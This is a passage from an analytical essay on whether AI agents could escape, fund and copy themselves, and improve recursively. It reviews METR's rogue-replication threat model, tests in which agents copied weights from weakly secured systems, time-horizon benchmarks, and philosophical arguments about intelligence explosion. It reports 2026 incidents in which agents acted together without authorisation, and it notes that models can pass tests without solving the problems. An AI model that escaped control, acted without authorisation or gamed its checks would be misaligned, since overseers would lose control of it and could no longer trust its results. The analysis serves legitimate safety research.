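However, these results are from April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the same model that lost money in Anthropic's office shop, and its successors are far better at both business and programming. Today's agents can presumably do whatever it could, but its failures are much weaker evidence of where they would get stuck.

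In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found no decisive barrier to escaped agents forming a large population that supported itself through crime and ran on hardware it had bought or rented. METR based this on estimates of the size of criminal markets and the difficulty of shutting such agents down, not on watching agents try. The analysis also assumed the agents already had their own weights. AI companies guard the weights of their best models, and the agents that succeeded in RepliBench faced simple security.

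An agent can run copies of itself without having the model's weights, as long as somebody pays for access. Coding agents already start and instruct other agents in ordinary work. The customer pays, and the company that runs the model can cut off access at any time. In 2026 incidents, including a hacking case that METR investigated, agents acted together without authorisation. This shows initiative, but not that agents can fund or improve themselves.

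### Staying on task

In the earlier example, an agent growing at 50% a month needed 17 months to reach 1,000 copies. It would have to pursue the same plan throughout without making a mistake it could not repair. No test comes close to measuring that. The closest thing to a standard measure is METR's "time horizon", which rates the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they take people.

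METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the nonprofit calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

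where P is the agent's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A 12-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also does not mean that the agent is dependable. If b is 1, for example, an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks.

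The horizon has grown quickly. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours by the end of that year, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview measured at least 16 hours in May 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, gave a more recent doubling time of about three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year.

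The longest estimates are very uncertain. METR warns that its task suite, as of May 2026, could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, says the uncertainty is mainly because the suite has few long tasks and the best models can already do most of them. Of 19 software engineering tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. With only five left unsolved, one lucky or unlucky result can change the estimate a lot.

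The human times are also uncertain. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people who had done them, and the rest had estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if the human times are all off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. The doubling time would barely change, because an error that affects every model equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

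The units may not be equal either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. The chart's early growth from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier to achieve than its more recent growth from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

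METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results on abilities that matter for AI research, and the rest of its title adds that these are "getting harder to measure". Progress on tasks that a computer can check was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent building its successor would need this sort of judgement to decide which experiments deserved its scarce compute.

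There is a similar gap between benchmarks and daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside the companies. For tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Those projections extend METR's line using a general index of AI ability, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the extrapolation than against METR's measurements. Still, it suggests that messy work in a company is much harder for agents than a tidy task with a clear finish.

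Cotra, however, suggests that a project's total length might matter less if agents could reliably do 80 hours' worth of human work. A one-hour debugging task is nearly impossible to divide among agents, but a project that takes months usually breaks into smaller pieces, so some agents might manage the project while others did the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

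### From six links to a chain

The table grades the six steps of the bootstrapping argument. No step is graded "in the wild", which would mean that an agent had completed it outside a test, without people funding or managing the operation.

| Link | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent earns more than it costs to run | Shown only in tests | Simulated vending businesses made far more than the models cost. AI-run machines have made real sales |
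| It pays for hardware | Shown only in tests, and only in part | Agents rented cloud machines in 2025 but struggled with identity checks. They did not use money they had earned |
| It runs more copies | Shown only in tests | Agents could copy weights from weakly protected systems, but not keep copies running reliably |
| The copies earn money and do research | Not shown | Agents do both kinds of work separately, while people pay the bills and choose the research |
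| They produce a better system | Not shown | Conitzer's experiment produced a much weaker model. Laboratories produce better ones with people in charge |
| The better system repeats the cycle | Not shown | There has been no first cycle to repeat |

A laboratory has its biggest advantage over a lone agent at the fifth link. AI already contributes to research at Anthropic, which METR assessed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and some programs have improved parts of their own code. But Cotra judged in *Six milestones for AI automation* (April 2026) that if teams of agents replaced all the people doing AI research, they would probably get "catastrophically stuck" within weeks. Cotra was not certain, and would not have been totally shocked to learn that agents could already make some slow progress alone. Companies have no reason to test this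 by removing their human researchers.

Even if agents had passed every link in the table, that would not show they could reliably complete the whole route, because the chances multiply, as in the earlier example with 80% per step. An agent that succeeded at each link 90% of the time would complete all six only 53% of the time. Good's argument needs the cycle to repeat, and the agent would complete three rounds in a row about 15% of the time. A 90% rate is generous for most of these links, and nobody has a success rate for the last three.

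Tests also give the agent a clean start. Vending-Bench 2 provides $500 and a working vending machine, the Remote Labor Index provides clients, and METR provides a well-defined task with the right tools installed. In the chain, each link would start with whatever the previous one left behind. An agent that cheated its suppliers to raise money might have a frozen bank account when it tried to pay the hosting company. The passes also came from different systems. GPT-6 Astra made the most money from vending machines, Fable 5 did the best freelance work, and the replication results come from a much older model.

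The multiplication can also underestimate the chance of success. An agent that fails an identity check might try another company, so it could complete a step even if most attempts fail. Many agents could also try. If 100 agents each had an independent 1% chance of completing the chain, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63%. But their chances may not be independent, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same places, and a hosting company that learned to recognise one copy could turn away the others.

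## Does it follow that a smarter machine would build a still smarter one?

Suppose an agent completed all six links once and built a successor more capable than itself. Good assumed that the successor and every machine after it could do at least as well. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split this reasoning into premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

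### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers used three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. This is a very high bar, and a machine that outdid every scientist at science might still fall well short of it. The argument runs:

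1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.

Each premise comes with the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to build them. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. The machines themselves might not be motivated to build successors. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the incentives of a capable, goal-seeking system are more complicated than the classic arguments assume.

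Chalmers defended the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The critics discussed below mostly accept this premise, at least for the sake of argument.

The second premise depends on people creating AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers pointed out that getting better at conceiving them would not produce geniuses. Machine learning is a better candidate because developers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer.

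The third premise contains Good's chain. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its maker by an amount Chalmers called δ (delta). It builds a machine at least δ more intelligent than itself, and so on until the total gain is large enough. Chalmers justified this with what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its makers, the best machine it can design is 10% more intelligent than the best they could design.

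The thesis does not have to hold forever, because 49 generations that each gained 10% would be enough for a hundredfold increase. Chalmers showed that the argument also works for an ability narrower than general intelligence, such as programming, if better programmers can create still better ones. Other abilities would then improve only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability.

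### What if each gain is smaller than the last?

Every machine could build a smarter one without any of them becoming much smarter than humans. Suppose the first machine beats its human makers by 1 point on some scale of intelligence, the second adds half a point, the third a quarter and the fourth an eighth. The fourth machine is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875 points above those humans. If the gains keep halving, each new machine closes half the remaining gap to 2 points, so none ever reaches 2.

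Chalmers gave a similar example in percentages, with gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. These compound to a total gain of about 21%, however many generations follow. The table compares this with constant gains and with gains that shrink more slowly.

| Gain in each generation | Intelligence after 10 generations | After 50 | Generations needed for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.6 times the start | 117 times | 49 |
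| 10%, then 10% divided by 2, by 3, by 4 and so on | 1.33 times | 1.56 times | About 60 billion billion |
| 10%, then half the previous gain each time | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | Never |

In the second row, intelligence has no upper limit, but in practice that hardly matters.

Working faster would not raise the limit in the third row. Chalmers considered machines that double in speed with each generation. If the first successor takes two years to build, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so even an unlimited number of generations would take only four years in total. With a constant 10% gain per generation, intelligence would pass every finite level within those four years, if physics allowed it. If the gains started at 10% and halved each generation, intelligence would end up 21% above its starting level.

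The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that shrinking gains would reach a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his argument defines each step as a gain of at least δ, so the gains cannot shrink toward zero. This is logically correct, but it leaves open whether real machines would keep making steps that big. Chalmers agreed that the proportionality thesis was the central question. He had no "knockdown argument" that AI++ was possible, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on the thesis.

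A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences proposed a parody that shows why the thesis matters. A "superteacher" is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would believe this. A teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily turn out pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains can only learn so much. Good's argument has the same form, so accepting it requires a further reason to think that designing machines is different from teaching people.

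Chalmers's main evidence was the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He suggested that Turing's advantage in design ability over an average human was fairly small, but that it allowed Turing to design a computer where the average human would design "nothing of importance". The philosopher David Thorstad makes two good objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). First, Turing is a single example from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so his case does not show that large gains would continue through many generations. Second, the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, and Turing's computers could not design anything.

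Chalmers had a fallback argument that does not need the thesis. Even if machines could not become much more intelligent, they could become faster and more numerous. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, which would put it far beyond us in practice, whatever its intelligence. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a limit on intelligence would keep machines close to the human level, but it depends on having hardware that can run them that fast.

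### Chollet's objections and Yudkowsky's replies

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. He expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI over a long time, but denied that this AI could then build something greater than itself. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded.

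Chollet's first objection was that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a clever child who grew up without other people would not learn to read or do science. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random chance on average across all possible problems. From this he concluded that general intelligence does not exist, and that improving an AI's "brain" alone would achieve little.

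Yudkowsky replied that the theorem counts every possible world equally, including worlds with no patterns, unlike ours. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is one half before any flips and about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule adapts to any fixed bias towards heads or tails, and does only slightly worse than a 50-50 guess if the coin is fair. It is therefore more general than a rule that always predicts 73% heads, and a person, who can also spot repeating patterns, is more general still. As for people with high IQs, Yudkowsky pointed out that humans all have much the same brain, and that the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets does not show that humans cannot reach the Moon.

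We can learn little about machines from IQ comparisons among humans, and Yudkowsky is right about the theorem. Chollet's claim that AI systems are extremely specialised was true when he made it, but a leading model today can write software, run a simulated business and work on mathematical proofs.

Yudkowsky is less convincing on how quickly a machine could learn. His favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed what humans had learned about it. But Go has complete, simple rules, so the program could produce all the experience it needed by playing against itself. AI researchers, by contrast, have to wait for training runs. Yudkowsky correctly says that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot, but a machine might still need a lot.

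Chollet's emphasis on civilisation may also support the view he opposes. If great intellectual achievements come from many minds sharing tools and records, thousands of AI agents could share them too. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem shared both, with help from OpenAI's staff.

Chollet's second objection was that self-improving systems are everywhere, and none has exploded. Better manufacturing robots can make still better ones, a bigger empire can conquer more land, and a richer investor can make more money. In each case, he argued, some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck or something starts to counteract the growth. He even claimed that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period.

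Yudkowsky disputed the claim that feedback never produces explosive growth, noting that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially. He added that feedback loops run at very different speeds. In a nuclear weapon, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons, and the loop is over almost instantly. These examples refute the claim. However, an economy that grows 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, which is too slow to call an explosion, and Yudkowsky gives no evidence that AI research is more like a bomb than like an economy. Chollet's examples still show that a feedback loop alone is not enough to produce explosive growth.

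Chollet's third objection concerned science, which he considered the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI. Discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries, and the number of scientists has grown enormously. Yet in his judgement, physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. He thought this was partly because researchers need ever more training and specialize in ever narrower subjects.

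Yudkowsky broadly agreed about the recent past but mostly blamed bureaucracy, which he did not expect to hold back a single machine. He also noted that each new human has to learn everything from the beginning, while a machine can copy what another machine knows. This second explanation is better than the bureaucracy one, for which he offered no evidence. But copying knowledge does not make the remaining problems easier. If physics slowed down because physicists had already made the easiest discoveries, machines would face the same problem once they caught up.

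Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but still had to use ordinary computers, progress might speed up only 50-fold. So even a leading believer in the intelligence explosion expected bottlenecks to absorb most of the gain, though he thought the remaining speedup would be enough for one.

### Why growth might slow down

Thorstad's paper is more careful than Chollet's essay. Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that their intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it exceeded ours by orders of magnitude.

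Thorstad thinks the claim that intelligence would keep growing rapidly needs strong evidence, because rapid growth is rare and seldom lasts. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years at a doubling every two years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a well-known 1960 model of world population, which fitted past data well and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth slowed instead. A period of rapid growth is therefore weak evidence that the growth will continue, and showing that an explosion is physically possible is not enough.

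One reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back, so the fish that remain are warier and live in deeper water. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Machines might avoid some causes of this decline, such as the years a human needs to learn a field. But Thorstad argues that they would face the same shortage of easy ideas, since the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in the researchers.

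He accepts that this may not prevent research from going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know today. His argument concerns improvement over many orders of magnitude, where even a small decline in each cycle would add up. So it is a stronger objection to Chalmers's AI++ than to a machine that far exceeds the best humans at research, which might take only a few more rounds of improvement to reach.

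Another reason is that some parts of the work may be hard to speed up. Suppose a project has ten stages that each take a month, and machines make nine of them 1,000 times faster. The project will still take slightly more than a month, so it is only about ten times faster overall. In AI research, the slow stage might be building chip factories or waiting for a training run. According to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI*, Mechanize co-founder Matthew Barnett raised a similar objection to Anthropic's expectations in 2026, citing "data and compute bottlenecks".

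Thorstad sometimes overstates this point. He writes that one bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion, but by his own arithmetic it would only limit the speed. A tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one. Researchers can also look for ways around a bottleneck, such as methods that need fewer training runs, though it is unclear whether they would find them faster than new bottlenecks appear.

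Physical limits will eventually matter. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes chips hard to cool. The technology entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins argued that exponential growth must end because it uses up resources exponentially. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections with short replies, answers that the limits still leave room for enough intelligence to transform the solar system. It gives no calculation, but Chalmers also thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the maximum possible intelligence. Software could also still improve if transistors stopped shrinking. The 700-fold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 came from better methods.

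Thorstad's last reason is that ability grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. If intelligence works like this, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

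How serious this is depends on the scale. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead in Elo rating can expect to score ten points for every one the weaker player scores, and with an 800-point lead the ratio is 100 to 1. A steady rise in the rating is therefore an exponential rise in that ratio. Chalmers had noticed that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Thorstad can fairly ask the believers which scale they mean, and why a gain on it should bring an equal gain in design ability. But his own evidence that progress is linear also depends on the choice of scale.

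### Did Bostrom misread Moore's law?

Bostrom's equation calculates how fast a system's intelligence grows by dividing the effort put into improving it by its resistance to improvement. He gave several reasons to think that resistance would be low. Some were ordinary improvements, such as better hardware or letting the system read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad considers these plausible but far too small to cause an explosion. He thinks other reasons, such as the possibility that one clever programming idea would be enough, only restate the claim that resistance would be low, without evidence.

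Bostrom based his most mathematical argument on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposed that, before machines contribute much to their own design, a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Each doubling adds more capacity than the last for about the same effort, so resistance to improvement must fall as capacity rises. If the machine then does the research, with effort proportional to its capacity, doubling its capacity doubles the effort and halves the resistance, so it improves four times as fast. In this model, capacity reaches infinity in a finite time.

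Thorstad replies that transistors are not intelligence and that the effort was not constant. The research effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that resistance was rising, which would rule out an intelligence explosion.

The 18-fold increase does not show this by itself. With a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about 3 million-fold over those 43 years. Each doubling came to require 18 times as much effort, but the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom's equation uses resistance per unit added, so it would still imply an explosion if intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors.

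Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore rests on his other point, which is a good one. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and it would be strange to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence instead rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the transistor count, resistance did increase, and Bostrom's history does not support an explosion.

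### Does help from outside rule out feedback?

Some recent sceptics rely less on theories of growth and more on what AI companies have done. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls recursive self-improvement "unobserved". He argues that companies have made progress by spending more and more on people, data and computers, and that people came up with every major new design between 2023 and 2025. If AI were improving itself, each further improvement should need less human effort and computing power. Instead, annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points to 3.6.

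The test is a poor choice because scores can't exceed 100%. A model that goes from 40% to 56.1% eliminates about 27% of its errors, while one that goes from 90% to 93.6% eliminates 36%, although its gain looks much smaller.

El Louadi also presents a graph in which progress from 2012 to 2025 follows a smooth line, with no sign of AI speeding itself up. He calculated the line from the growth in training compute, using a scaling law to work out how much the models' errors should have fallen, rather than plotting measured results. This calculation leaves out improvements in method, so it could not have shown a speed-up that came from AI finding better methods.

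Rising inputs do not rule out feedback either. Suppose a laboratory doubles its research budget, and AI tools make each dollar of research 50% more productive. It will make progress three times as fast. If good ideas also become three times harder to find, progress will be no faster than before, even though the AI is helping just as much. Someone who looked only at the budget and the results would see spending double while the pace of progress stayed the same. A company may even spend more because AI has made research a better investment.

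In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The amount of code is a bad measure of progress, but the increase suggests that AI can take over part of the work while a company's spending keeps rising. El Louadi's argument works better as a warning against reading too much into past progress, because inputs grew throughout and we can't tell from it what would happen if they stopped.

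A related objection is that a system is not improving itself if others do the essential work. Pickering (2026), in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, calls what laboratories do now AI-assisted development, because people still choose the objectives and check the data. That description is reasonable, but it does not determine how fast the laboratories can progress. Bacteria in a dish get all their sugar from outside, yet they multiply exponentially until it runs out. The pace of AI development depends on whether outside inputs, such as human work, have to grow along with the process, and whether they can.

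In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. If it is the whole laboratory, including its staff, then laboratories have been improving themselves for years. Salvaggio's more useful point is that every loop of improvement needs some signal for judging which changes are better. Salvaggio quotes *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which describes each loop as a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment".

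Developers have trained models using the automatic checks available in programming and mathematics, which helps explain why models have improved so quickly in these subjects. Research judgement is much harder to check. Salvaggio compares a closed loop without good signals to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, where the sound builds into a screech.

Salvaggio's main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers that people had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. The agents had to design and run their own studies without seeing the papers, and the human authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering but failed badly at the research. They did not respond properly to feedback and kept using approaches that obviously weren't working.

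This is a better objection than the question about the "self", because the agents could not do a job that is essential to a laboratory. They may learn to do it, but until then human judgement will be a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes, however fast the rest of the work becomes.

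## Do logic and the theory of computation limit self-improvement?

A theorem that no program can improve itself past a certain point could settle the argument without any experiment. Yampolskiy expected the debate to continue until someone found an insurmountable obstacle or an existence proof. Logic and computer science offer several possible obstacles, concerning what a machine can prove about itself, what it can learn without new data, and how quickly any machine can solve certain problems. An obstacle matters here only if it would stop machines near the human level, because a limit far above that would still allow superintelligence.

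### A machine that makes only proven improvements

In the 2000s, the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with an ordinary program for its task, an exact description of its own code and hardware, some assumptions about its surroundings, and a formula for scoring its results. While the ordinary program works on the task, another part of the machine searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would lead to a higher expected score than continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine switches. The machine can replace any of its code, including the part that searches for proofs.

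If the starting assumptions are true, every change the machine makes raises the expected score. But the proofs are hard to find. If each line of a proof has ten options, there are 10^100 possible proofs of 100 lines, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need 10^82 seconds to check them all. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Yampolskiy describes such a search as optimal in theory but infeasible in practice. Gödel's work also implies that some true statements have no proof within the machine's system, so the machine could miss real improvements however long it searched.

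Today's AI models find proofs far more efficiently than a blind search does, as they did for the Navier–Stokes problem. They could probably prove that some faster pieces of code always give the same output as the code they replace. Proving that a new training method will produce a better AI researcher is much harder, because the proof would need exact assumptions about the training data, the problems the researcher will face and what counts as good research, and nobody knows how to write these down. A machine that accepted only changes it could prove were improvements would therefore stop improving well below the human level.

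### Can a machine trust its successor?

Even a machine that was excellent at finding proofs would have a problem with building successors. Suppose it acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, using a set of axioms and rules called T, and it is deciding whether to build a smarter successor that follows the same policy, also using T. It cannot check all the successor's future decisions in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe in T really is safe.

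In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules out this guarantee. It applies to any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic. Writing □P for "T proves P" and ⊢ for "proves", the theorem is:

If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P

T can prove "if T can prove P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. If T could prove this for every statement, it could also prove that 1 = 2. The first machine can therefore approve only decisions that it could itself have proved safe, which removes much of the reason to build a smarter successor.

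One way around this is to give each successor slightly weaker axioms. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic. T1 adds the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same assumption about T1, and so on. A machine that uses T49 can trust a successor that uses T48, which can trust one that uses T47, and so on down to T0. This chain is long enough for Chalmers's example, in which 49 generations with gains of 10% were enough to increase intelligence a hundredfold. A longer chain could start at T1,000,000. Each smarter machine has to reason from weaker assumptions, which is awkward but gives no reason to expect the chain to end near the human level.

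People cannot prove that their own reasoning is sound either, but they still teach students who surpass them, and AI researchers build models that they do not fully understand. Löb's theorem is a serious problem for anyone who wants a mathematical guarantee that a long line of successors will stay safe, but it does not prevent a machine from building those successors.

Yampolskiy also mentions the "procrastination paradox", in which a machine never makes an improvement because making it later would always be just as good. This could happen only if waiting had no downside. An agent that rents its hardware by the hour, for example, has a good reason to make the change now.

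### Testing instead of proving

AI developers mostly rely on experiments. They make a change, test the result and keep the change if the score goes up. Some self-improving programs work the same way, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but doesn't use proofs.

A useless change can pass a test by luck, but repeating the test makes this less likely. Suppose a system tries 1,000 changes, of which only 10 are useful. The useful ones always pass the test, while each useless one has a 5% chance of passing. About 60 changes will pass, about 50 of them useless. If the system tests those 60 again, only two or three useless changes should survive, and a third test will probably eliminate them. Repeated testing takes more compute, but far less than searching through every possible proof.

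However, a flaw that does not affect the score will pass every time. Yampolskiy worries that such errors could build up over the generations, like harmful mutations, until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors. Human programmers also leave hidden errors and have to fix them later. The errors could slow self-improvement and make it dangerous, but it is hard to see why they would become unmanageable just at the human level.

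Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a method that could determine, for every possible program, whether it has some particular behaviour. Developers do not need such a method, because they only have to judge the programs that they or their AI systems have built. Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid the theorem, but points out that they are still hard to compare. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, it is unclear which is more intelligent. A system can test a successor more intelligent than itself fairly easily where answers are easy to check, but not where judging an answer takes as much insight as producing it.

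### What can a machine learn without new data?

A different objection is that a machine cannot learn much about the world by rewriting its own code. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, based this argument on Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs in the light of evidence:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis H before seeing the data D. P(H|D) is its probability afterwards.

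For example, suppose an AI researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a new training method works. A trial run will look good 80% of the time if the method works and 10% of the time if it does not. After one good run, the probability that it works is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. However clever the researcher is, the formula gives the same answer for the same prior and the same result. A second good run would raise the probability to about 94%.

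Benthall considered four ways a machine might get better at prediction and argued that each has a limit or depends on something outside the machine. The last column gives reasons there may still be a lot of room for improvement.

| What the machine could improve | Benthall's limit | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of its calculations | They cannot be better than perfect | Real systems use rough approximations |
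| Speed | The hardware sets a maximum | Better algorithms get the same answer in fewer steps |
| Its prior | It has no sound way to improve this without data | It can learn better starting assumptions from past data |
| Its data | None, but the data has to come from outside | It may already have access to more than it has studied |

Benthall concluded from this that changes to algorithms alone would not produce an intelligence explosion, and that a machine would mainly need faster hardware and better data. He conceded that the argument is "not a decisive" one.

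In an online discussion of Benthall's paper, *Don't Fear the Reaper*, one reader said that Benthall had shown only that self-improvement must stop somewhere, which most people already accepted. If the limit is far above human ability, it will not prevent superintelligence. Another reader added that to prevent an explosion, resistance to improvement would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence within the range that matters. In Bostrom's equation, a machine that is twice as intelligent puts in twice the effort, so if resistance also doubles, the machine improves no faster than before. Benthall's paper includes this calculation but no evidence that resistance would rise so steeply near the human level.

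These replies are convincing. Some people learn far more than others from the same books, so data cannot be the only thing that matters. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen steeply, so the methods of 2019 were far from the limits in Benthall's table.

Yampolskiy describes a more mathematical version of the objection, from a proof by Mahoney. The algorithmic complexity of a program is the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reproduce it. If a program rewrites itself n times with no outside input, anyone could reproduce the final version from the first version and the number n. Writing down n takes about log2(n) bits, so a million rewrites add only about 20 bits of complexity. This seems to leave almost no room for improvement.

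But a program can have a very short description and be extremely capable. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and a short program that searched every possible game would play perfectly if it could finish. A better chess program may contain no more information in Mahoney's sense, but it finds a good move in seconds.

Yampolskiy's own attempted impossibility proof also leaves out time. He supposes that a program cannot solve a certain problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. Since the rewriting was part of what the program did, he argues, it could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning would show that nobody can learn Japanese, because anyone who will one day speak it must already be able to.

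### Practice without human data

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and its successor AlphaZero learned chess the same way. Training makes the program more likely to play winning moves, and because its opponent improves at the same rate, the games remain challenging.

Benthall's ideal reasoner would learn nothing from these games. The best move in any position follows from the rules, so an ideal reasoner would know it as soon as it knew the rules. A real machine cannot work out all the consequences of what it knows, so it can learn a great deal just by calculating.

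Language models can practise in a similar way on problems with answers that a computer can check. Suppose a model attempts a programming problem 100 times, and three of its programs pass the tests. Training on those three makes similar solutions more likely. Ten of the next 100 attempts may pass, and the model can move on to harder problems. It can also set its own problems, for instance by putting a mistake into a working program for another copy to find. But if all 100 attempts fail, the model has no success to learn from. It can also learn bad habits if it finds ways to pass the tests without solving the problem.

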